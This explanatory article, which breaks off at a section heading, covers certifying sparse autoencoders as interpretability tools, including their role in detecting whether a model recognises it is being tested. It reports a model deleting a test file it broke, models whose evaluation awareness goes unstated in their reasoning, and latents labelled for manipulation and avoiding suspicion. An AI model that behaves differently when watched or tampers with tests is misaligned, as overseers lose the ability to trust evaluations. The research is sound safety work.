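# What it would take to certify interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders

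## What a sparse autoencoder does and what a certificate would say

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into separate signals that a person can inspect. SAEs belong to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used them in safety assessments. But an SAE can be wrong, and the field has no accepted procedure for establishing when one is right. Such a procedure would end in a certificate, which is a stated claim about the tool, with its limits and a bound on the chance of error.

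### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer of the network, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that later layers use as their input. An activation can also be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Most work on SAEs therefore assumes that a property of the text, such as being in French, corresponds to a direction in this space. Under this assumption, an activation is the sum of the directions for the properties present, each multiplied by the property's strength. The properties that a model represents or uses in this way are called its features.

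A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can use this extra room. The researchers trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

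Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it causes interference. A reading along one feature's direction also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Interference is low when most features are absent most of the time, because rare features seldom occur together. Superposition would explain why inspecting neurons one by one gives muddled results. It is also the reason for giving an SAE many more units than the activation has dimensions.

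### Encoding and rebuilding an activation

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation x into a long list of numbers, one for each of its units, or latents. Almost all of these numbers are zero, which is what "sparse" refers to. The decoder turns the list back into an approximation of x. In the SAEs that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, latent i fires with strength

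zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

where eᵢ is the direction along which the latent reads, aᵢ is a fixed offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds up one direction dᵢ for each latent that fires, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + Σ zᵢ dᵢ

The full set of directions dᵢ is the dictionary. Training adjusts all these quantities to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

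‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The sum penalises firing, so training favours using few latents, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The sum includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise training could shrink every zᵢ and lengthen every dᵢ to match, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Later designs control sparsity differently. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest latents, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent.

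A model with two dimensions and three features is small enough to work through by hand. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three directions of length one at 120° to each other. Let them stand for French text at (1, 0), program code at (−0.5, 0.87) and signs that the model is being tested at (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose the SAE has three latents with exactly these directions, and all offsets are zero. The SAE then encodes an activation by taking its dot product with each direction and setting negative results to zero.

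| Features present | Activation | Products (French, code, test) | Latents (French, code, test) | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French at 2 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| French at 2, test at 1 | (1.5, −0.87) | 1.5, −1.5, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

When only French is present, the SAE works perfectly. When French and test are both present, interference from French exactly cancels the test signal, so the test latent does not activate. A slower method that searched for the best sparse combination would have found both features, because only one mixture of two of these directions produces that activation, but the encoder makes a single pass without searching. When all three features are equally strong, they cancel out and leave the same activation as an empty input. No method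 could recover the features from that activation, even though the reconstruction error is zero.

The penalty also pushes latents to fire too weakly, an effect known as shrinkage. With λ at 0.1, rebuilding the French activation exactly gives a loss of 0.2, all from the penalty. If the latent fires at 1.95 instead, the loss falls to 0.1975, with 0.0025 from error and 0.195 from the penalty. Templeton and colleagues believe shrinkage significantly harms their SAEs.

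Explained variance is the usual measure of how well an SAE rebuilds activations. It is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of the model. Each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents firing on an average token. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

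Explained variance is easy to compute, but an SAE can score high on it and still miss the part of the activations that matters. The measure weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which can differ greatly from how much the direction affects the model's output. Shi and colleagues review two examples. Braun and colleagues (2024) found an SAE that had 593 latents around one high-variance direction. An SAE trained to preserve the model's later activations and output had only two there, and replacing the values along that direction at positions after the first token barely changed the output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), working without an SAE, isolated a component that typically held 6 to 7% of the variance in the vectors for various concepts. Swapping that component for another concept's brought the other concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials,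 while swapping the rest of the vector did so in 5%. This second result comes from proprietary models and has not yet been replicated.

A latent starts out as an unlabeled number, so a researcher or another language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and writes a short description, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this label is a hypothesis. It has to predict how the latent behaves on passages that were not used to write it.

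### Safety readings and their two kinds of error

Safety teams look inside models because a model's outputs can omit information the teams need. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards present-day safety work, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The team wants to catch misaligned behaviour that the written reasoning does not reveal and to find the causes of incidents. Anthropic has already used SAE latents as one of several tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which covered issues including sabotage and exploiting flaws in training rewards. For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the outside summary *White-Box Interpretability* lists latents with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

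If a model internally represents its situation as a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence about what it will do in real use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports such cases in Claude Opus 4.6, found with a related tool that translates activations into sentences. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the tool registered test recognition at a rate above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model's written reasoning hardly mentioned it in most of them.

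Conclusions of this kind feed into formal safety arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the numbered claim that severe, pervasive and still undetected misalignment is unlikely, given the company's alignment assessment. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. A faulty reading from an interpretability tool could therefore end up supporting a safety claim.

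A false alarm occurs when a latent with a worrying label fires for a harmless reason. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet questions about itself, one of the latents that fired most strongly had a label about AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control. They warned against inferring malicious goals, since the model might use a concept of harmful AI to explain that its training made it harmless. Labels can also be too narrow. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of that work, objects that the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent usually fires on inputs unrelated to the bridge. A developer who takes such labels at face value may retrain or hold back a sound model, or learn to ignore alarms.

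A false all-clear occurs when a latent does not fire even though the model represents the property, as happened with the test latent in the worked example. Cancellation is one cause. Lamsiyah and colleagues also point to splitting, where one concept is spread over several latents, and absorption, where a specialised latent fires in place of a broader one on some inputs. For example, a latent for coding exams might fire while the general "test" latent does not. A false all-clear is probably more dangerous than a false alarm, because a silent latent gives people no reason to investigate.

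Reducing false activations can cause a sparse autoencoder to miss more features that are present. In the pentagon of Elhage and colleagues, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature at strength 1 produces a spurious reading of 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. An encoder offset of −0.31 removes this reading, but it also keeps the neighbouring latent at zero when that latent's own feature is present alone at a strength below 0.31.

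Interpretability has had this problem before. People relied on convincing-looking saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. But as Dana recalled in 2023, the maps failed under simple transformations of the image that didn't affect the classifier.

### The four parts of a certificate

A certificate for an interpretability tool has a claim, a scope, a procedure and an error bound. Take a modest one for the latent labelled "test":

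- **Claim:** the latent fires on passages that openly mention a test of the model.
- **Scope:** one model, one layer, one SAE, and English chat transcripts from a named source.
- **Procedure:** draw 300 such passages at random from material that nobody used to train the SAE or label the latent, with the firing threshold fixed in advance, and count the misses.
- **Error bound:** if there are no misses, the true miss rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. A latent that missed 1% or more would get through 300 independent passages without a miss less than 5% of the time.

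Each part limits what a reader may conclude. The example does not cover French transcripts, a later version of the model, or how often the latent fires when no test is mentioned.

At least one published framework has all four parts. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replace a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction. They measure the resulting predictions on held-out text and derive a ceiling on the original model's average prediction loss, which holds except with a probability chosen beforehand. For GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the ceiling was informative because it was below the loss of guessing uniformly among all tokens. They leave the meaning of individual latents outside their scope, so their certificate could be sound even if the label "test" were wrong.

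A benchmark score provides less than a certificate would. It summarizes results on a fixed set of tasks and is mainly useful for comparing one SAE with another. An explained variance of 65%, for example, doesn't establish whether a particular latent can be trusted on a particular transcript. An expert's opinion can be well founded and useful, but another team has no rule for repeating the judgment and no error rate to attach to it. In a case study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Shi and colleagues cite, for example, the researchers reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and presented that figure as their own judgment.

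Almost any claim a certifier might want to make involves three properties. Faithfulness is agreement with the model, either in its predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activations (predictive faithfulness) or in what the unmodified model uses to produce a behaviour (causal faithfulness). Stability is the extent to which retraining the SAE or changing its settings yields the same latents and conclusions. Coverage is the share of what the model represents that the SAE captures, including rare features and every occurrence of each feature.

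### No list of the true features

The sample certificate above is limited to passages that openly mention a test, because a person can tell whether a passage does so by reading it. A safety team wants to know about passages on which the model represents a test but gives no sign of it, and nobody has the right answers for those.

The central difficulty in certifying an SAE is that there is no list of the language model's true features to check it against. The training loss can't show whether an SAE has found those features, because it rewards only reconstruction and sparsity. In the worked example, reconstruction was perfect even though every feature was missed. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no clear "ground truth" objective to optimise. They could not estimate how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has or say how they would know they had found them all, and they thought it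 quite likely that they were short by orders of magnitude. The number of latents doesn't show how many features there are, because the researcher chooses the dictionary size. The team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, noted that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

There is also no settled definition of what such a list would contain. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. If any function of the input counts, then so do arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". If only properties that people understand count, the definition excludes whatever a model has discovered that people have not. They used the third, in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that it was slightly circular. It is also of little use to a certifier, who can examine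 the actual network but not the hypothetical larger one. A certifier therefore cannot test the unqualified claim that a latent is a true feature, and needs a claim for which somebody can obtain the right answers.

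## Stating the claim to be certified

Nobody can certify the claim "this SAE is trustworthy". It does not specify what people will trust the SAE to do, on which texts, or how often it may be wrong, so no test could disprove it. It also lumps together properties that don't always occur together, such as preserving the model's predictions and having accurate labels. The claim in the sample certificate for the "test" latent is much narrower, but a certifier can check it by counting misses. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise grade the evidence for a particular claim in a particular setting, rather than giving a whole study one grade.

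### Four kinds of claim

In their survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four kinds of claim about SAEs. A recovery claim is that the SAE finds a structure specified in advance. A claim about meaning is that a latent's label correctly predicts when the latent fires or what it does, and that the label doesn't fit other latents equally well. A claim about mechanism is that an explanation identifies a computation the unmodified model uses. A usefulness claim is that the SAE helps with a stated task.

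Evidence for one kind of claim does not automatically support another. Suppose a latent fires on positive film reviews, and strengthening it makes a model write more positively. The latent then predicts sentiment and helps control it, but the model may use something else to judge a review. An edit can even change the model's answer through a computation it doesn't normally use. Usefulness also depends on the task. One project in the survey removes information about a text's language to improve searches across languages, while another strengthens the same kind of information to make a model answer in a chosen language.

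Lamsiyah and colleagues set out what would count as weak, moderate and stronger evidence. They divide usefulness into prediction and control.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a latent | The label fits selected passages that activate the latent | The label predicts firing on unseen passages, with and without the property | The label survives near misses and counterexamples, and separates the latent from similar ones |
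| Prediction | A correlation in the training data | Accurate predictions on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline | The predictions generalise and are calibrated, rival methods had the same information, and checks rule out confounding and leaked data |
| Mechanism | Latents fire together, or behaviour changes without adequate controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Controlled changes of meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of alternative pathways |
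| Control | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with other abilities checked | Comparison with equally well-tuned alternatives, and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

The table has no row for recovery, which researchers can measure directly only in artificial data built from known features. It also doesn't define its grades by sample size or error rate, both of which a certificate has to include. "Moderate" evidence could come from thirty held-out passages or thirty thousand.

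### An explanation as a surrogate model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a way to make such claims precise. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and so found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper argues that interpretability needs the statistical discipline that neuroscience adopted after such results.

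It treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model that stands in for the network when someone wants to answer certain questions. Three choices define the task:

- a set of queries, with a weight for each, written μ. A query can concern what the network does on its own or what it would do if someone forced an activation to a given value.
- a class of admissible explanations, such as single directions, one-sentence labels or small subnetworks.
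- a measure of error, D, which compares the explanation's answer with the network's.

The score of an explanation e is its average error over the queries:

L(e) = average over queries q, weighted by μ, of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The best explanation is the one in the class with the lowest L. Many familiar scores have this form, including the error rate of a probe, which is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. For a probe, the queries concern the network's ordinary activity, the admissible explanations are usually linear classifiers, and the error is the rate of wrong classifications.

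The choice of error measure D alone can decide whether a tool passes. Suppose a model recognises that it is being tested in 5% of transcripts, and a latent meant to detect this never fires. The latent's readings are right 95% of the time, so it looks excellent if D counts all mistakes together, but it gets the worst possible score if D counts only missed cases. A safety team that fears a false all-clear should therefore ask for the miss rate separately.

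The framework doesn't stop developers from choosing queries or a class of explanations that favour their own tools. The paper proposes only that they disclose the choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption. It also exempts exploratory work, so a researcher can use an SAE to come up with hypotheses without a certificate but needs one to report any of them as a finding.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

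*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that people often lump together as fragility. Estimation error is the most familiar. A result may change with the seed, the dataset or the settings, or a team may test many latents without correcting for the number of tests. If the team screens a million latents for one that tracks test recognition, using a 5% significance threshold, it should expect about 50,000 hits even if none does. Corrections, repeated runs and more data help.

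Misspecification means that even the best explanation in the class fits badly. If a model represented "this is a test" along a curve, no single latent could capture it well, however much data the SAE was trained on. The paper uses "residual risk" for the lowest error any explanation in the class can reach, which shows whether the class is adequate.

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. More data of the same kind will not distinguish between them, and a narrow confidence interval around one explanation's score does not show that others score just as highly. The paper presents this as the deepest of the four problems.

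A measurement may not support the claim being certified. For example, a probe may read a property from activations very accurately, but that doesn't establish that the network uses the property or even computed it, since the information may already have been present in the input words. Comparing the results with those from randomised networks can expose much of this problem.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

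The paper illustrates non-identifiability with a network that can be checked by hand. To make this concrete, let the input X be 1 if a prompt contains a cue that it is a test, and 0 otherwise. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X. The model gives a cautious answer, written 1, if either unit is on. The caution can be explained by A alone, by B alone, or by both units together. Each explanation treats any unit it leaves out as permanently off.

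| Query | Model | "Only A" | "Only B" | "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a cue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt without a cue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cue present, A switched off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cue present, B switched off | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No cue, A switched on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No cue, B switched on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations fit the ordinary prompts perfectly. "Only A" and "only B" contradict each other, but no number of additional ordinary prompts would show which is wrong. Preferring simple explanations makes matters worse here, because a certifier would reject "A and B", the only explanation that passes every query in the table, and still have no way to choose between the other two, which are equally simple. The interventions on single units do distinguish the explanations. Until somebody carries them out, a certifier should report all the explanations that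 fit.

This network is a case of overdetermination, in which a system really contains several causes that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Overdetermination is mainly a problem for methods that intervene on a model. A certifier who only switched A off would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the model ignores A. The remedy is to try a wider range of interventions, but in a large network a redundant pathway may matter only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

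Underspecification occurs when the evidence is too limited to choose between explanations, even if the network itself has no redundant causes. It mainly affects methods that fit patterns in data, including SAEs. For example, in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to print a special mark when it recognised a test. In one set of reasoning problems, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this opening word predicted the mark with an AUC of 0.973. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On those problems, a latent for the opening word would be almost indistinguishable from a latent for test recognition. A certifier can narrow the class of explanations, or add prompts on which the two latents would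 behave differently.

### Whether there is one true explanation

Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm, which interpretability should discover. Pragmatists regard explanations as models that people build to predict and control a system, so different purposes may call for different explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatist side, but does not conclude that all explanations are equally good. Once someone fixes the queries, the class and the error measure, which explanation scores best is a matter of fact. The paper also points out that realists must solve the problem of non-identifiability too, because evidence that fits several algorithms can't show which one the network implements.

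Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which realism about features would be justified. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K directions from a dictionary of M, that the features present can always be worked out from the activation, and that the inputs use every combination of K features in many different proportions. They prove that no other dictionary can describe all the activations with fewer than K features per input. A dictionary with fewer than M directions would need at least 2K features for some inputs, and one with the same M and K must be the original with its directions reordered. The theorem does not exclude larger dictionaries that also use up to K features per input.

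The result shows what would follow if language models were built this way. Peng and colleagues stress that it does not prove they are, and note that a sceptic could take such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the assumptions. They tested the theory by predicting which features SAEs should share when they differ in size or training data. The predictions held for two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. This is encouraging for realists, but it does not show that a latent about test recognition in a chat model corresponds to a real feature. Even under the theory, an SAE could not separate two features that always occurred together in its training data.

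A certifier can usually leave this dispute open, because both sides can accept a certificate that a latent predicts some independently checked property with a known error rate. If the certificate also says that the latent is *the* model's feature for that property, the certifier must show that no rival would predict the property as well.

### The running example: "it recognised no test"

Suppose a model behaves well in a safety evaluation, and its developer wants to show that it didn't do so only because it was being tested. The developer writes in the safety report, "Latent L shows when the model recognises a test, and the model recognised no tests in this evaluation."

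Developers already use SAEs in similar ways. Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, describes how Anthropic's researchers found that latents related to evaluations fired more often as the later training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 progressed, and then steered the model along them. The developer's sentence goes further, because it draws a conclusion from a latent's silence. It combines several claims that could be true or false separately:

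| Claim | What it concerns | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| When L fires, the model recognises a test | Meaning | L fires when a user asks for help with a school exam |
| When the model recognises a test, L fires | Coverage | L is silent in cases where recognition is established |
| L stayed below a threshold fixed in advance throughout the evaluation | Observation | L crosses the threshold on one token |
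| The model uses what L reads when it decides how to behave | Mechanism | Well-controlled interventions on L have no predicted effect |
| A retrained SAE would give the same verdict | Stability | No latent in the new SAE behaves like L |
| Reviewers who consult L judge evaluations better | Usefulness | They do just as well with a simple probe |

The observation is easy to certify because anyone with the transcripts, the model and the SAE can repeat it. The all-clear depends mainly on coverage. The sentence as worded doesn't require the claim about mechanism, but that claim matters if L fires, because a model might recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

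The word "recognises" needs a definition before anyone can test either of the first two claims. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Anthropic likewise wrote in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations appear "largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". These findings concern information in the activations, and the model may not conclude from that information that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), rewriting the prompts reduced one model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8% at telling the two kinds apart, but a probe on the model's internal states could still separate them with an AUC of at least 0.98. A latent that tracked the same information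 as this probe could fire reliably on test prompts even when the model failed to identify them as tests.

To measure misses, a certifier needs to know whether the model recognised a test in each transcript. Donnelly and colleagues explain why the obvious sources can't supply this. A transcript's origin doesn't settle the question, because ordinary users also test models, and a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request. Asking the model afterwards creates a new interaction, and its answer may not reflect what it recognised in the original. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being evaluated unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

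Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their tool that translates activations into sentences. They checked it indirectly and found that it indicated test awareness more often on evaluations than on real conversations, and less often after they made the evaluations more realistic. This is good evidence that the tool responds to something relevant, but it does not give a miss rate.

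Donnelly and colleagues tried to supply the missing labels by training a model. They started from Qwen3.5-27B and trained it on invented documents about a family of models that print "§" whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training largely removed talk of evaluations from the model's written reasoning. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the model printed "§" in 5.0% of answers, and in 94.3% when they told it in the instructions that it was being evaluated. When they told it that it was not being evaluated, the rate fell below 1% on every benchmark where they tried this.

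Even this label is narrower than the word "recognises" suggests. The mark tracked signs that a prompt was a test question, such as a fixed answer format, but not suspicions about the purpose of a request. It was also rare on tasks that required the model to use tools, even when the instructions mentioned an evaluation. The researchers tested three methods against this label: linear probes (median AUC 0.66), a method that translates activations into likely words (0.72), and a language model trained to answer questions about activations (0.63). These medians are across four benchmarks, with each method at its best settings. The researchers did not test SAEs. A certifier could train one on this model and measure how often its best candidate for L failed to detect the mark, but would then have to argue that the result applies to the developer's model.

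SAEs have probably already missed a case. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file that it had broken. According to Anthropic's system card, the tool that produces sentences indicated thoughts about a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens. SAE latents indicated deliberate rule-breaking, but none indicated awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to believe the sentences and suspected that its SAEs were too small or otherwise limited. The case is not certain, because those sentences can contain invented details, but the task's instructions mentioned rewards, which gave the model good reason to expect grading.

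The certifier has to measure L's miss rate on transcripts like those in the evaluation, because an overall miss rate does not show where the misses occur. Suppose L misses half of all cases in which the model recognises a test. If the misses are independent and equally likely everywhere, the chance that L misses ten such cases in a row is about 0.1%. But if L works on quiz questions and never responds during tasks with tools, it could have the same overall miss rate and would miss all ten cases in an evaluation that uses tools.

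## Testing on systems whose features are known

No one knows the correct features of the developer's model, so a certifier can instead run the same kind of SAE on a different system whose features are known and count how many it finds. This tests what Lamsiyah and colleagues call a recovery claim, but the result applies to the SAE method, not to the developer's own SAE.

### Making activations with known features

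The simplest such system does not involve a language model at all. Researchers choose some features and generate artificial activations from them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, do this on a large scale:

1. For each feature i, draw a random direction fᵢ of length one. There are more directions than dimensions, which creates superposition.
2. For each artificial activation, decide which features are present. Feature i has a set probability pᵢ. The program draws a number for it from a bell curve and switches the feature on if the number exceeds a cutoff that the curve passes with probability pᵢ. Correlated draws make some features tend to occur together.
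3. Draw a strength cᵢ for each feature that is on.
4. Apply the hierarchy. "Golden retriever" can be on only if "dog" is on, and if two mutually exclusive features such as "dog" and "bird" are both on, the program keeps one at random.
5. Add everything up, with a constant b: x = b + Σ cᵢ fᵢ.
6. Train an SAE on the activations x alone, then compare its latents with the directions and with the record of which features were present.

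The standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees that extend three levels below the root, and each parent has four mutually exclusive children. The most common feature fires in 40% of activations and the rarest in 0.05%, and an average activation contains 34 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they expect SAEs for real language models to have fewer latents than the models have features.

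### Scoring the match

Two scores measure success. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares directions. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. An algorithm pairs latents with features, using each at most once, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. With dⱼ as the direction that latent j writes, scaled to length one, the score for L latents and N features is

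MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) × Σ over pairs |dⱼ · fᵢ|

F1 measures how well each latent detects the feature whose direction it matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the benchmark reports the average over latents. For example, if a feature is present in 100 of 10,000 activations and its latent fires 120 times, 80 of them correctly, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80 and F1 is 0.73.

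A certifier needs both scores, because a latent can have the right direction and still never fire for the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. Of the 22 matched features, 2 never activated their latents in a well-trained SAE, and 17 never did in a degraded SAE, including some with a cosine similarity above 0.99. One cause is that Bal's measure, like MCC, ignores the sign of the similarity, so one latent can match two features that point in opposite directions even though it fires for only one of them.

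Neither score falls when an SAE has no latent for a feature. With 4,096 latents, both scores could be perfect while 12,288 features went undetected. A certificate that quotes these scores should therefore also give the share of all features recovered. It should give the formulas too, because *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses MCC for a different quantity, the correlation between a latent's activations and the true strengths of its feature.

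### How much sparse autoencoders recover

The best F1 on SynthSAEBench was about 0.88, achieved by Matryoshka SAEs, whose training forces the first few latents to reconstruct the activation without the rest. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained linear probes on the correct feature labels, and these averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Allowing more latents to fire at once raised recall but lowered precision, so changing that setting could not improve both.

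The benchmark also shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the underlying features. Matching Pursuit SAEs pick latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. They had the highest explained variance of any design but poor recovery scores (MCC and F1). When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the explained variance of these SAEs rose while both recovery scores fell, because the SAEs had become better at using the overlap between features to rebuild activations.

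Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a larger gap in a simpler experiment. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time and no correlations or hierarchy. The SAEs were configured to match, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 firing at once. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent was above 0.8. In the uniform setting, every feature was equally common. In the long-tailed setting, which is closer to what people see in practice, firing rates ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 316,000.

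| SAE design | Features recovered, uniform | Features recovered, long-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

BatchTopK differs from TopK only in letting the number of firing latents vary between activations, as long as the average over a batch meets the target. In the uniform setting, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the known features. In the long-tailed setting, all four designs explained about 71%.

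In the long-tailed setting, almost all the features the SAEs found were among the most common. The way the researchers drew the firing rates is part of the reason explained variance can be high when recovery is so low. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct most of its input without learning the rare features. A safety team may care most about the rare ones, since a model might recognise a test, or plan to deceive, in only a tiny share of its training text.

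TopK's success depends on the setting. Choi and colleagues generated 768-dimensional data in 16 settings, varying the number of features and how unequal their frequencies were. With equal frequencies and 3,072 features, the directions TopK learned had an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones. With 12,288 features, the average was 0.18, barely above the roughly 0.14 expected from the closest of 12,288 random directions. The researchers add that nobody knows which setting best resembles a real model.

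Rankings of designs can even reverse on the same benchmark. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked Matryoshka first, though they did not test TopK. The two teams used different settings and scores. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over the true features, so each feature without a good match lowered the score, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso averaged over latents. Certifying a design as the best on SynthSAEBench therefore requires specifying the score and the settings.

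### The objection that synthetic data assume the answer

All these datasets build activations by adding up a few directions, as SAEs assume language models do. If language models work differently, a perfect score on synthetic data is little evidence that an SAE can find their features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts may not be linear, that they had to guess the number of features and the strength of the correlations, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to model.

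They reply that the benchmark sets a minimum standard. If an SAE fails on data constructed to make the theory true, the theory cannot be the reason, and the SAE is unlikely to work on a real model. They also point out that their data reproduce several patterns known from language models, such as probes outperforming SAEs. This makes the data more credible as a stand-in, although quite different data might produce the same patterns.

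The reply works only if the synthetic problem is no harder than the real one. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting could only be harder, but their synthetic data are unusually crowded, with one active feature for every five dimensions. SynthSAEBench has one for about every 23, and the SAEs they trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B had one active latent for every 7 to 29. Crowding increases interference, so part of the failure may come from the synthetic test being harder than the real problem.

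A failure is much more informative if another method solves the same problem. TopK solved the uniform setting, so the activations contained enough information to identify the features BatchTopK missed. Choi and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. Their method replaces the encoder's single pass with a search for the best sparse combination for each activation. It recovered nearly all the directions and strengths in all 16 settings, so SAE failures on those data were due to the SAEs themselves. Nobody has reported a method that recovers everything in the long-tailed experiment in 100 dimensions, so it is harder to say how much of that shortfall was avoidable.

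Failing a synthetic test is a good reason to withhold a certificate from an SAE design, provided the features were recoverable, but passing one mainly justifies further testing. Synthetic data can also show whether a score computable on real models is reliable. For instance, across the settings Choi and colleagues tested, SAEs whose directions agreed more closely between seeds had usually recovered more of the true directions (correlation 0.90).

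### Networks with known parts

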